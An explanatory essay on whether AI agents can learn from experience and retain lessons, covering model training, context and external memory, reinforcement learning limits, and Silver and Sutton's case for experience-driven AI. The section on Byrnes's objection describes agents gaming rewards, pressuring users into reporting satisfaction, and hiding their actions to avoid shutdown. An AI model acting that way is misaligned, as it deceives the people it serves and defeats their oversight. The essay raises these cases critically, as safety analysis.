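# Whether AI Agents Can Learn from Experience, Keep Their Lessons and Surpass Human Ability

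## What learning from experience means for an AI system

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing files, and observing the results. These actions and results make up the agent's experience. Most agents today are built around a large language model, which gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote. An agent learns from experience only when something that happened in its own work changes how well it works later.

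Some researchers, notably David Silver and Richard Sutton, expect learning from experience to carry AI past human ability. However, most agents in use keep nothing from their work unless other software saves it. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes deployed agents as largely static, with fixed parameters, so what an agent finds out in one interaction does not naturally improve its behaviour in the next.

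### How developers train a model, and why they then leave it alone

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, an algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes in its *Glossary* that it is often poor at answering questions or following instructions.

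A second stage, post-training, deals with that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those made in low-scoring attempts less so. This works without showing the model a correct answer, as long as there is a way to score its output.

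Scores can come from people who rank two or more outputs, or from a program that checks the result, for instance by running code against its tests. Researchers call a reward grounded when it measures the consequences of an action rather than a person's judgement made beforehand. For example, a manager's approval of an agent's sales plan is a judgement, while the sales figures three months later would be a grounded reward.

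Experience already plays a part in making these models, but normally only until release. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on how to measure learning, describes the usual pattern, in which a model is trained offline on data and users work with a frozen copy of its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a way for such frozen models to adapt, attributes this pattern to the cost and complexity of updating parameters continually. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, add two difficulties. Changing even one fact, such as the name of a head of state, requires retraining or directly editing the weights, and either can damage other abilities. A single set of weights also serves millions of users whose histories and preferences differ. Keeping the weights fixed also lets a developer test a model before release and know that users are getting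 the same model.

A model is fixed only between versions. Using it does not change it, but developers issue new versions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts continued fine-tuning among the ordinary ways of keeping a model up to date.

### Context windows, harnesses and sessions

If the weights do not change, everything the model takes in during use has to reach it as text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the output of any tools. Anthropic likens it to working memory. Engineers measure it in tokens, fragments of text that for Claude average about 3.5 English characters. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the company's current flagship models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent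 can fill even a window of that size, because the contents of every file it reads and the output of every program it runs are added to it.

Text in the context window can change what a model does. For example, a model shown three examples of an unfamiliar format will usually produce a fourth. This change in behaviour is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness, which is roughly the same as "scaffolding", is the software that gives the model tools, files and memory and runs it as an agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests to the systems that carry them out. An agent is therefore a model plus a harness, so it can change even if its model stays the same.

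A session is one continuous run or conversation. When it ends, the working context goes, unless something has stored it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, states that each session begins with a fresh context window. (Usage varies. In *Scaling Managed Agents* the word "session" means a stored log of everything that happened, which lies outside the context window and outlasts it. A log of that kind preserves the events, but it affects the agent's later behaviour only if the harness fetches part of it back into the context.)

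### One lesson and the three places it can live

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to enter its clients' invoices in a ledger. One client's billing software prints 125000 for a job that cost $1,250, so the agent enters $125,000. Later it compares the ledger with a bank statement, finds a payment of $1,250, works out that this client lists prices in cents, and corrects the entry. The agent now has information that was not in its training text, because it concerns one private company's software. How long the agent keeps this lesson depends on where the lesson is stored.

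At first the lesson is in the current context, and the agent divides that client's figures by 100 for the rest of the session. Learning this way is quick and easy, but the lesson disappears with the context when the session ends, and the next morning the same agent enters $125,000 again. The lesson can also be lost during the session. When a context window is nearly full, many applications have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may drop details. For example, a summary that reads "entered forty invoices, corrected one error" leaves out the need to divide this client's figures by 100.

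The harness can instead save the lesson to external memory: a note, a file or a database outside the model. The note survives the end of the session, and the harness puts it back into the context when the agent next works for that client. Commercial memory features work in roughly this way. It may seem odd that an unchanged model should behave differently, and a formula from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, makes the reason plain. In slightly simplified notation, the agent draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution

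P(*a* | θ, *I*, *o*, *m*)

where θ stands for the weights, *I* for the standing instructions, *o* for what the agent currently observes and *m* for whatever the harness has retrieved from memory. With θ and *I* fixed and the same invoice on the screen, a different *m* still gives a different distribution over actions.

The note's content matters too. Luo and colleagues distinguish raw records of what happened, reflections that correct or criticise one such record, and general rules drawn from many. For the invoices, the raw record would be the full log of the day's entries, and a reflection would be "this client lists prices in cents". Only after handling several clients with unusual invoices could the agent draw a general rule, which might be "check the unit against a bank payment before posting a new client's first invoice". Such a rule takes up far less space than the logs it came from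 and could help with clients the agent has never seen.

External memory is attractive because, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* points out, people can inspect it, edit it and hand it to another agent. But a stored note has no effect until the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats its memory files as context, not as enforced configuration, so a note makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

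The last place to store the lesson is the weights. The firm, or the model's developer, could train the model further on records of correctly entered invoices until it handled this client correctly without a note. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the context and remains after the session ends. But the weights do not change during a session, so somebody has to collect the records and run the training. The training can also go wrong. The model might begin dividing other clients' prices by 100, or lose some unrelated ability, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if the client later changes its software, nobody can delete the lesson from the weights as they could delete a line from a note.

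Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a regular trade-off in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Moving a lesson from weights to external memory to context makes it easier to write and easier for people to read, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks. They conclude that the three places complement one another and are not simply interchangeable. That seems right for the bookkeeping agent, since a note is enough to record one client's odd format, while the general habit of checking units would be worth having in the weights of every copy.

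### Remembering, improving and learning to learn

People use the word "learning" for several achievements, and an agent can manage some without others. If the agent is asked next week which unit the client uses and answers "cents", it has remembered a fact. It may still type $125,000 when the next invoice arrives, perhaps because the harness did not retrieve the note for that task, or because the model misread the note as being about someone else. Asawa makes this point against tests in which a model has to recall details from a very long conversation, since recall does not necessarily show learning that improves later work.

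Doing better because of the fact is a further step. Here the agent enters $1,250 at the first attempt, and does so as a result of the earlier mistake. The causal part is easy to get wrong, since a good score may have other explanations. The model may have been strong to begin with, or may have reasoned for longer about this particular invoice; as Hou and colleagues observe, extra computation at the time of use can improve a single answer and leave the system just as it was. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for learning agents, isolate the effect with a measure they call gain. They run the same system twice through a sequence of tasks, once keeping its experience and once with a reset before every task. For task number *t*, the gain is

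g(*t*) = r(*t*, experience kept) − r(*t*, reset)

where r is the score on the task. Say an agent with its notes enters 95 invoices in 100 correctly, and the same agent without them 80. Its gain is 15 points. A stronger model that gets 97 right either way has the better score and a gain of zero. A retained lesson, properly speaking, is one that shows up in this kind of comparison, as a measurable improvement in a later task or session.

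Research on continual learning studies how a system can improve over a long sequence of tasks, which takes more than retaining one lesson. Asawa defines continual learning as learning that needs few examples, takes place while the system operates, and stays stable over long periods. Over a year, the bookkeeping agent might meet two hundred clients, each with some peculiarity. If the first client then replaces its billing software and starts listing prices in dollars, an agent that follows its old note will record $1,250 as $12.50. The agent has to notice the change, drop that note, and keep its notes on the other 199 clients. Asawa gives the example of a database whose owner renames the columns, after which an agent relying on what it learned earlier writes queries that fail. A system can do badly by forgetting too much or by revising too little, and a bigger memory fixes only the forgetting.

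An agent can also get better at learning, which is different from getting better at a task. Suppose the agent starts testing each suspected rule on several past invoices before saving it to its notes. If it then needs fewer mistakes to reach each new lesson, and fewer of its lessons turn out false, it has become better at learning as well as at bookkeeping. *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) presents a working system along these lines. The agent proposes changes to itself, and an editable component forecasts how each change will affect its results on particular tasks. The system then uses the actual results to improve the forecaster. The forecasts grew more accurate as the system ran, and the agent outperformed HyperAgents, the self-modifying system on which Zhao built, in all four fields tested, including coding and the grading of olympiad mathematics.

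Researchers call improvement recursive self-improvement when it also makes a system better at producing further improvements. Wen (2026) stresses in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated improvement alone does not qualify. The survey finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but it finds no demonstration yet of self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

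### Past human ability, and past the end of the session

Claims about where learning from experience will lead AI systems use three levels of ability. A system is at human level in a kind of work when it does that work about as well as skilled professionals. It is superhuman in one domain when it outperforms the best humans there, as chess programs have for decades, though they can do nothing else. Superintelligence means ability well above that of the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superhuman ability in one domain is far short of superintelligence, and progress from one to the other is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

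The debate over learning agents centers on whether experience can help agents surpass human ability and whether deployed models keep the lessons of their own work. The answer to either question could be yes while the answer to the other is no, though the two are easily confused.

If experience can take AI systems past human ability but deployed models retain nothing from their experience, all the learning would happen before release. A developer would let a model practise on millions of tasks with grounded rewards, freeze the weights, and ship the result. Game-playing programs are a small precedent. A Go program trained by playing against itself can defeat the best human players with its weights fixed, without learning anything from those games.

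In the opposite case, agents keep every lesson but still do not surpass the best humans. The note about cents, and a thousand notes like it, would make the agent a more useful bookkeeper for that firm, but any attentive clerk would have learned the same lessons. Keeping them reliably does not give the model insights it could not reach in the first place, and when feedback is slow or ambiguous, there may be few new lessons to keep.

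Much of what makes a person good at a job is knowledge of that particular workplace, which training elsewhere cannot supply. An agent that starts every session afresh may outperform a new employee on the first morning but fall behind the same employee after six months. It is therefore much harder for an agent to surpass people at this kind of work if it cannot keep what it learns.

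## The argument that experience can take AI past human ability

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), make the best-known case that experience can take AI past human ability. Silver led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Their argument comes down to four premises:

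1. The human data that could still improve a strong AI system is running out.
2. An agent that imitates people, or whose rewards come from people's judgements, cannot get far beyond what people already know.
3. An agent's own experience has no such limit, because it becomes harder and richer as the agent improves.
4. Grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of actions, exist in most real work as well as in games.

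If these claims are true, agents that learn mostly from experience should eventually outperform the people whose writing they started from. The shortage of data matters least to the argument, because even unlimited human text would not contain a theorem that nobody has proved.

### The agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind

Silver and Sutton expect an agent to have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, in place of separate sessions. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice as the results came in. (Sutton's research on networks that keep updating their weights serves the same aim.)

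The agent would also act on the world directly, by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory, and its rewards would come from the results it observed. Silver and Sutton list profit, exam results, error rates and energy consumption among the possible signals. People can supply grounded rewards too, for instance by reporting that a cake tasted good.

Finally, the agent would reason about its experience without having to reason as people do. A model that imitates human reasoning copies human errors too. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have approached a physics problem in Newtonian terms, and that physicists moved beyond Newton's theory by running experiments. They suggest giving the agent a world model, a component that predicts the consequences of each possible action, including the reward. The agent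 would plan with these predictions and correct the model when they turn out wrong.

An agent that pursued one fixed signal, such as profit, would be hard to direct towards anything else. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. For a user who asks to get fitter, a neural network might compute the reward from three measurements:

reward = *w*₁ × (heart-rate score) + *w*₂ × (hours of sleep) + *w*₃ × (steps taken)

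The network could also combine the signals in more complicated ways. At the lower level, the agent learns to earn as much of this reward as it can. At the upper level, the user's reported satisfaction is used to adjust *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, sleep might count for more and steps for less. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

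### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

The clearest precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It began with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the probabilities to decide which continuations to explore and the estimates to judge where they lead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's top choice. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the search's choices and the estimates closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

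In self-play, the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the games never become too easy. Silver and Sutton want experience in general to have this property. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that were new to experts, and human players have since changed how they play.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applied reinforcement learning to mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks whether every step follows. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then attempted further problems, received a reward when the checker accepted a proof, and generated about a hundred million more proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

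AlphaProof is closer than AlphaZero to what laboratories do with language models, because it started from human work. It also had no opponent, and a proof checker rewards any correct proof, whether the statement is easy or hard, so someone or something has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

### How far human data limits an agent

Silver and Sutton write that most of the high-quality human data has been used or soon will be, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for either claim. The slowdown is also hard for outsiders to check because the leading models now combine human data with reinforcement learning, and a new model's improvement could come from either.

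The claim that imitation imposes a ceiling is partly right. A model that has read the work of thousands of specialists can combine knowledge that no single person has, and some discoveries may need nothing more. Human-judged rewards also limit an agent less than they first appear to, because people can often recognise a good solution they could never have found. A rater holds an agent back only when they fail to recognise something good, which does happen. A Go expert who scored moves by eye might well mark down a strong move that looked strange, and training on those scores would teach the program to avoid it. AlphaZero had no such rater, so it became more likely to play unfamiliar moves that won games.

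### How much an agent learns from each attempt

Outside self-play, experience does not get harder by itself. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), a program generates new puzzles, mathematics problems and graph problems during training and keeps their difficulty near the edge of what the model can do. On one task, DICE, this method reached 71.8, while the comparison methods levelled off at 33.3 or below. So the premise that experience keeps getting richer can hold for language models, at least where a program can produce and check an unlimited supply of problems.

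Even then each attempt teaches the model rather little. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method for mathematics and programming, the model writes a solution that may run to thousands of tokens and learns only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and about a hundredth of a bit when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In pre-training, by contrast, the model gets a correct answer to compare itself with at every token. AlphaZero did better than one bit per game as well, because its search supplied a target for every move.

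The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, makes the problem concrete. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm computes for each attempt

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and point out that it occurs on exactly the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. If the model solves a problem once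 in a hundred attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time.

### Rewards outside games and mathematics

Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulators, with their closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended work. They think it can now, because language models bring general knowledge and agents can operate computers as people do. But the range of tasks with dependable rewards is still narrow. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Developers can extend it to other tasks by having a model grade the work. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that as a reward becomes less independent of the model in training, the measured gains depend more on what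 the base model could already do and on patterns in the grader that the model can exploit.

Silver and Sutton are right that the world is full of measurable quantities, but many arrive too late or mean too little to be good rewards. An agent that writes sales plans and waits three months for each result gets four results a year, while AlphaProof could have a proof checked at once. Running many copies of the agent would produce more results but would not shorten the wait for each one. Sales may also rise because a competitor closed rather than because the plan was good, whereas the result of a Go game depends only on the players' moves.

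Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay themselves. They note that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, and they suggest that this may act as a natural brake on AI improvement. If so, agents could surpass human ability through experience much sooner in some fields, such as programming, than in others, such as medicine.

### Byrnes's objection to the reward scheme

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, accepts in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that agents of this kind will become superhuman. He objects to the claim that the two-level reward would let people steer them.

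The objection starts from specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not help, because a capable agent could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. The upper level of the scheme only chooses among possible reward functions. If there were a hundred adjustable numbers and every setting rewarded some dangerous behaviour, choosing the setting cleverly would not make the agent safe. In the follow-up *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that designers have to write reward functions in code, where they cannot simply write "and don't do anything we would hate".

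Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. An agent told to make paperclips would cause visible distress long before it used up the Earth's resources, and the reward would change in response. They also say that perfect alignment between what the agent pursues and what people want is not guaranteed. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today and will keep working for some time, but argues that it fails once an agent can plan well enough to get around the correction, for example by hiding what it is doing until nobody can switch it off.

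The disagreement is mainly about whether people would notice a problem while they could still fix it. Byrnes claims that every available reward is dangerous, but he gives examples rather than a proof, and someone may yet find a reward that works. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on the people proposing to build such agents, and a sketch of adjustable weights does not meet it.

Experience makes an agent better at whatever the reward measures, which may not be the skill people wanted if the measure is poor. In one example of specification gaming, an agent that shakes a fitness tracker gets an excellent score but learns nothing about fitness.

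### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

AlphaZero gained all its skill from experience, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text before its reinforcement learning begins. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, they drew *n* attempts, counted the number *c* that were correct, and computed

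pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that gets one attempt right in 256 has a pass@1 of 0.4% and a pass@256 of 100%. It can solve the problem but almost never does. If reinforcement learning teaches something new, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get hundreds of attempts.

Yue and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and tested it on 821 olympiad-style problems that were not in the training set:

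| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as reliable on a single attempt, but it could solve fewer problems overall. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, the base model solved 23, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Code and visual problems showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues attribute it to the enormous number of possible texts. When a model's output is far from what it usually writes, it is mostly nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps strengthening what the model already tends to write.

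One reply is that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base at every *k* up to 1,024. But guessing cannot fully explain why base models catch up under pass@*k*. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also caught up on code, where a model cannot easily guess a program that passes a full set of tests.

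Experiments with artificial tasks give better evidence of new abilities, because the researchers know exactly what the model learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, after which it could combine more operations than any training task had required. Further training to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues add in a blog post that practice on single operations was not enough, and that the training tasks had to require combinations.

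*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model that developed new procedures during reinforcement learning. The model first learned simple rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, under a length limit too short for writing out every step of the harder problems. Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Although it had never been shown a merged step, it had begun to combine steps, for instance turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. A pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, did something similar when simplifying logic circuits.

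These are new abilities in a reasonable sense, but the models built them from parts they already had, and sometimes having the parts is not enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could solve each piece of a chained algebra problem gained nothing from reinforcement learning on whole chains until its earlier training included some short ones. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests a way to reconcile this with the result of Yuan and colleagues, which is that learning depends both on whether the model has the component skills and on whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that had mastered every component still learned nothing, because they never got a whole problem right and so received no reward. They began to learn after they were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the components.

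Cai and colleagues applied the same remedy to real mathematics. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just past the limit of what a model could solve, showed it a stronger model's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The expansion is real, but part of it came from the teacher, and an agent that already leads its field has no stronger model to learn from. The algorithm also matters. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that GRPO had the best score on a single attempt but fell below the base model at 512 attempts, whereas a variant that learns only from rejected answers stayed ahead and widened its lead.

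Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that agents might escape the limit, since an agent gets new information from its surroundings while it works. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a model that could search a collection of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, reinforcement learning made five more questions solvable and one unsolvable, raising the total from the base model's 77 to 81. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, which seems generous. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, three became solvable and three became unsolvable, which gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance.

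On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model's rare successes common. It can also produce new procedures when the task requires them and the model sometimes reaches a full solution. Most of these studies use models of 32 billion weights or fewer and fairly short training, so results at the leading laboratories could differ.

The dispute also matters less to Silver and Sutton's conclusion than it may seem, because the base model's limits could lie beyond what people know. If a model would produce, once in ten thousand attempts, a proof that no mathematician has found, and a checker can pick it out, then bringing out that existing ability is enough to go beyond human knowledge.

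### The mathematical results of 2026

Something like this has now happened in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

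In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model working with no human input.

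On some problems, AI systems now do mathematics that the best humans had not managed. Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so the models cannot have copied the answers from human text. This shows that AI can surpass human ability in work with checkable answers, and it counts against any strong form of the claim that training on human writing limits a model to the human level.

This is weaker evidence that learning from experience was the cause. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours amount to about a century of agent time, and a search on that scale can find an idea that a model would rarely produce. The models' knowledge of human mathematics must have helped too. Separating these causes would require giving the same problems and computing time to the models as they were before reinforcement learning. The number of agents, the hours and the amount of human help describe how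 the systems tackled the problems, not where their ability came from. Mathematics is also the field most favourable to Silver and Sutton's argument, since a proof checker gives a fast and exact reward that a doctor or a manager never gets.

### Starting with human data or without it

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to do without human data. According to the article *Era of Experience* (2026), the company reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, the largest seed round ever for a European start-up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead add reinforcement learning to models pretrained on human text.

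Yue and colleagues describe a trade-off in training on human text. A model learns from it to make sensible attempts, without which it would almost never earn a reward, because the space of possible texts or computer actions is so large. But that training also makes the model less likely to try approaches that people have not tried. AlphaZero could start from random moves because every game of Go ends with a winner, however badly both sides play. A random sequence of characters is almost never a proof, and random actions in a laboratory would be unlikely to produce a drug.

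A company that gives up human data therefore needs another way to make early success possible, such as simulated worlds that begin with very easy tasks. It then has to get the agent to apply what it learned there to the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton wrote of combining AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth that models gained from human data, and did not call for giving up that data. Their main example from mathematics, AlphaProof, needed a hundred thousand human proofs before it could write its own.

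## Keeping lessons in text: notes, files and retrieved memories

The memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude save lessons as text for later sessions, and research on this approach has grown quickly. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025, and the number of papers rose most sharply in 2025.

### How a lesson reaches the next session

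The bookkeeping agent described earlier learned that one client's software prints prices in cents. For that lesson to help next week, the harness must record the session, a model must extract the lesson from the record, and the harness must store it. When a new invoice arrives, the harness must select the lesson from the store and insert it into the context, and the model must apply it. The lesson can be lost at any of these six steps.

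Sometimes there is no usable record. Claude's incognito chats and ChatGPT's temporary chats are designed to create no memories. A record can also omit the reason for an action. If the log shows that the agent changed $125,000 to $1,250 but leaves out the bank statement the agent had just read, nobody can tell from the log why it changed the figure.

Extraction depends on a model picking out what will matter later. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT turn long conversations into memories and told it to include dates. It left the dates out of most memories, so it did badly on questions about when things had happened.

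A stored lesson can go out of date, or a later entry can overwrite it. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's newest memory system, gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and still gets restaurants there after flying home. Companies also deliberately keep some information out of the store. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not save health information by default. Claude will therefore forget a user's gluten allergy unless the user changes a setting.

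Selection is necessary because a large store holds far more than any one task needs. Many systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings is

similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

where *q* is the embedding of the new task and *m* that of a stored memory. A score near 1 means that the two texts are close in meaning, and the harness fetches the memories with the highest scores. But similar wording does not guarantee that a memory is useful. If the firm has two hundred clients, a new invoice will resemble two hundred memories about invoices, and the one about cents may come eleventh when the harness fetches ten.

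Some products retrieve memories only for some prompts. Google says Gemini analyses each prompt to determine whether saved information or past chats would help. ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response either. If a system wrongly skips retrieval, its response will leave out a relevant lesson even if that lesson was stored perfectly.

The harness then inserts the selected text beside the instructions and the task, but the model can still overlook it. Chhikara and colleagues describe a user who mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions, and then asks about dinner. If the whole conversation is in the context, the relevant sentence is surrounded by thousands of tokens of code. Finally, the model must apply the lesson correctly. It might read the note about cents and divide the invoice number by 100 as well as the price.

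If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson would get through all of them only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). It is also hard to tell from the outside which step failed, because the agent enters $125,000 in every case.

### Keeping everything, or only selected facts

The simplest design puts the full history of past sessions into the context, without extracting or selecting memories. Chhikara and colleagues compared this with Mem0, their own company's memory system, on ten conversations averaging 26,000 tokens. The model answered 73% of questions correctly with the full history and 67% with Mem0, which suggests that condensing a conversation into memories loses useful information. But with the full history, the model read about fifteen times as much text for each question and typically took ten seconds to answer instead of less than one.

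A context window of a million tokens would hold about 38 such conversations, so keeping the full history can work for one person's chats for a while. It works much less well for a busy agent, because the agent's record includes every file it read and the output of every program it ran.

Mem0 keeps selected facts instead. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and writes out any facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact as a new memory, updates an existing memory with it, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or changes nothing. Later, the harness fetches only the memories related to the current question.

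Suppose the client with the odd invoices switches to listing prices in dollars. Mem0 could delete the memory about cents and add one about dollars. That would work for new invoices, but the agent would no longer have the rule it needs to recheck an invoice from last year. A second version of Mem0 reduces this problem by storing facts as a graph, a network of links such as "this client lists prices in cents". When a link goes out of date, the system marks it as invalid but keeps it, so the agent can still work out what used to be true.

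### Notepads and playbooks

In other designs the model keeps its own notes. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, and developers choose where to store them. The model can record warnings, plans and half-finished ideas as well as facts, but it has to choose what to record before it receives the later tasks that might need those notes.

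Rewriting the notes can be risky too. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a document of useful strategies and code, and has the model rewrite the whole document as it works. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email. After sixty steps the document had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent managed with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This single case does not show how often such collapses happen, but any system that lets a model rewrite all its notes at once runs the same risk.

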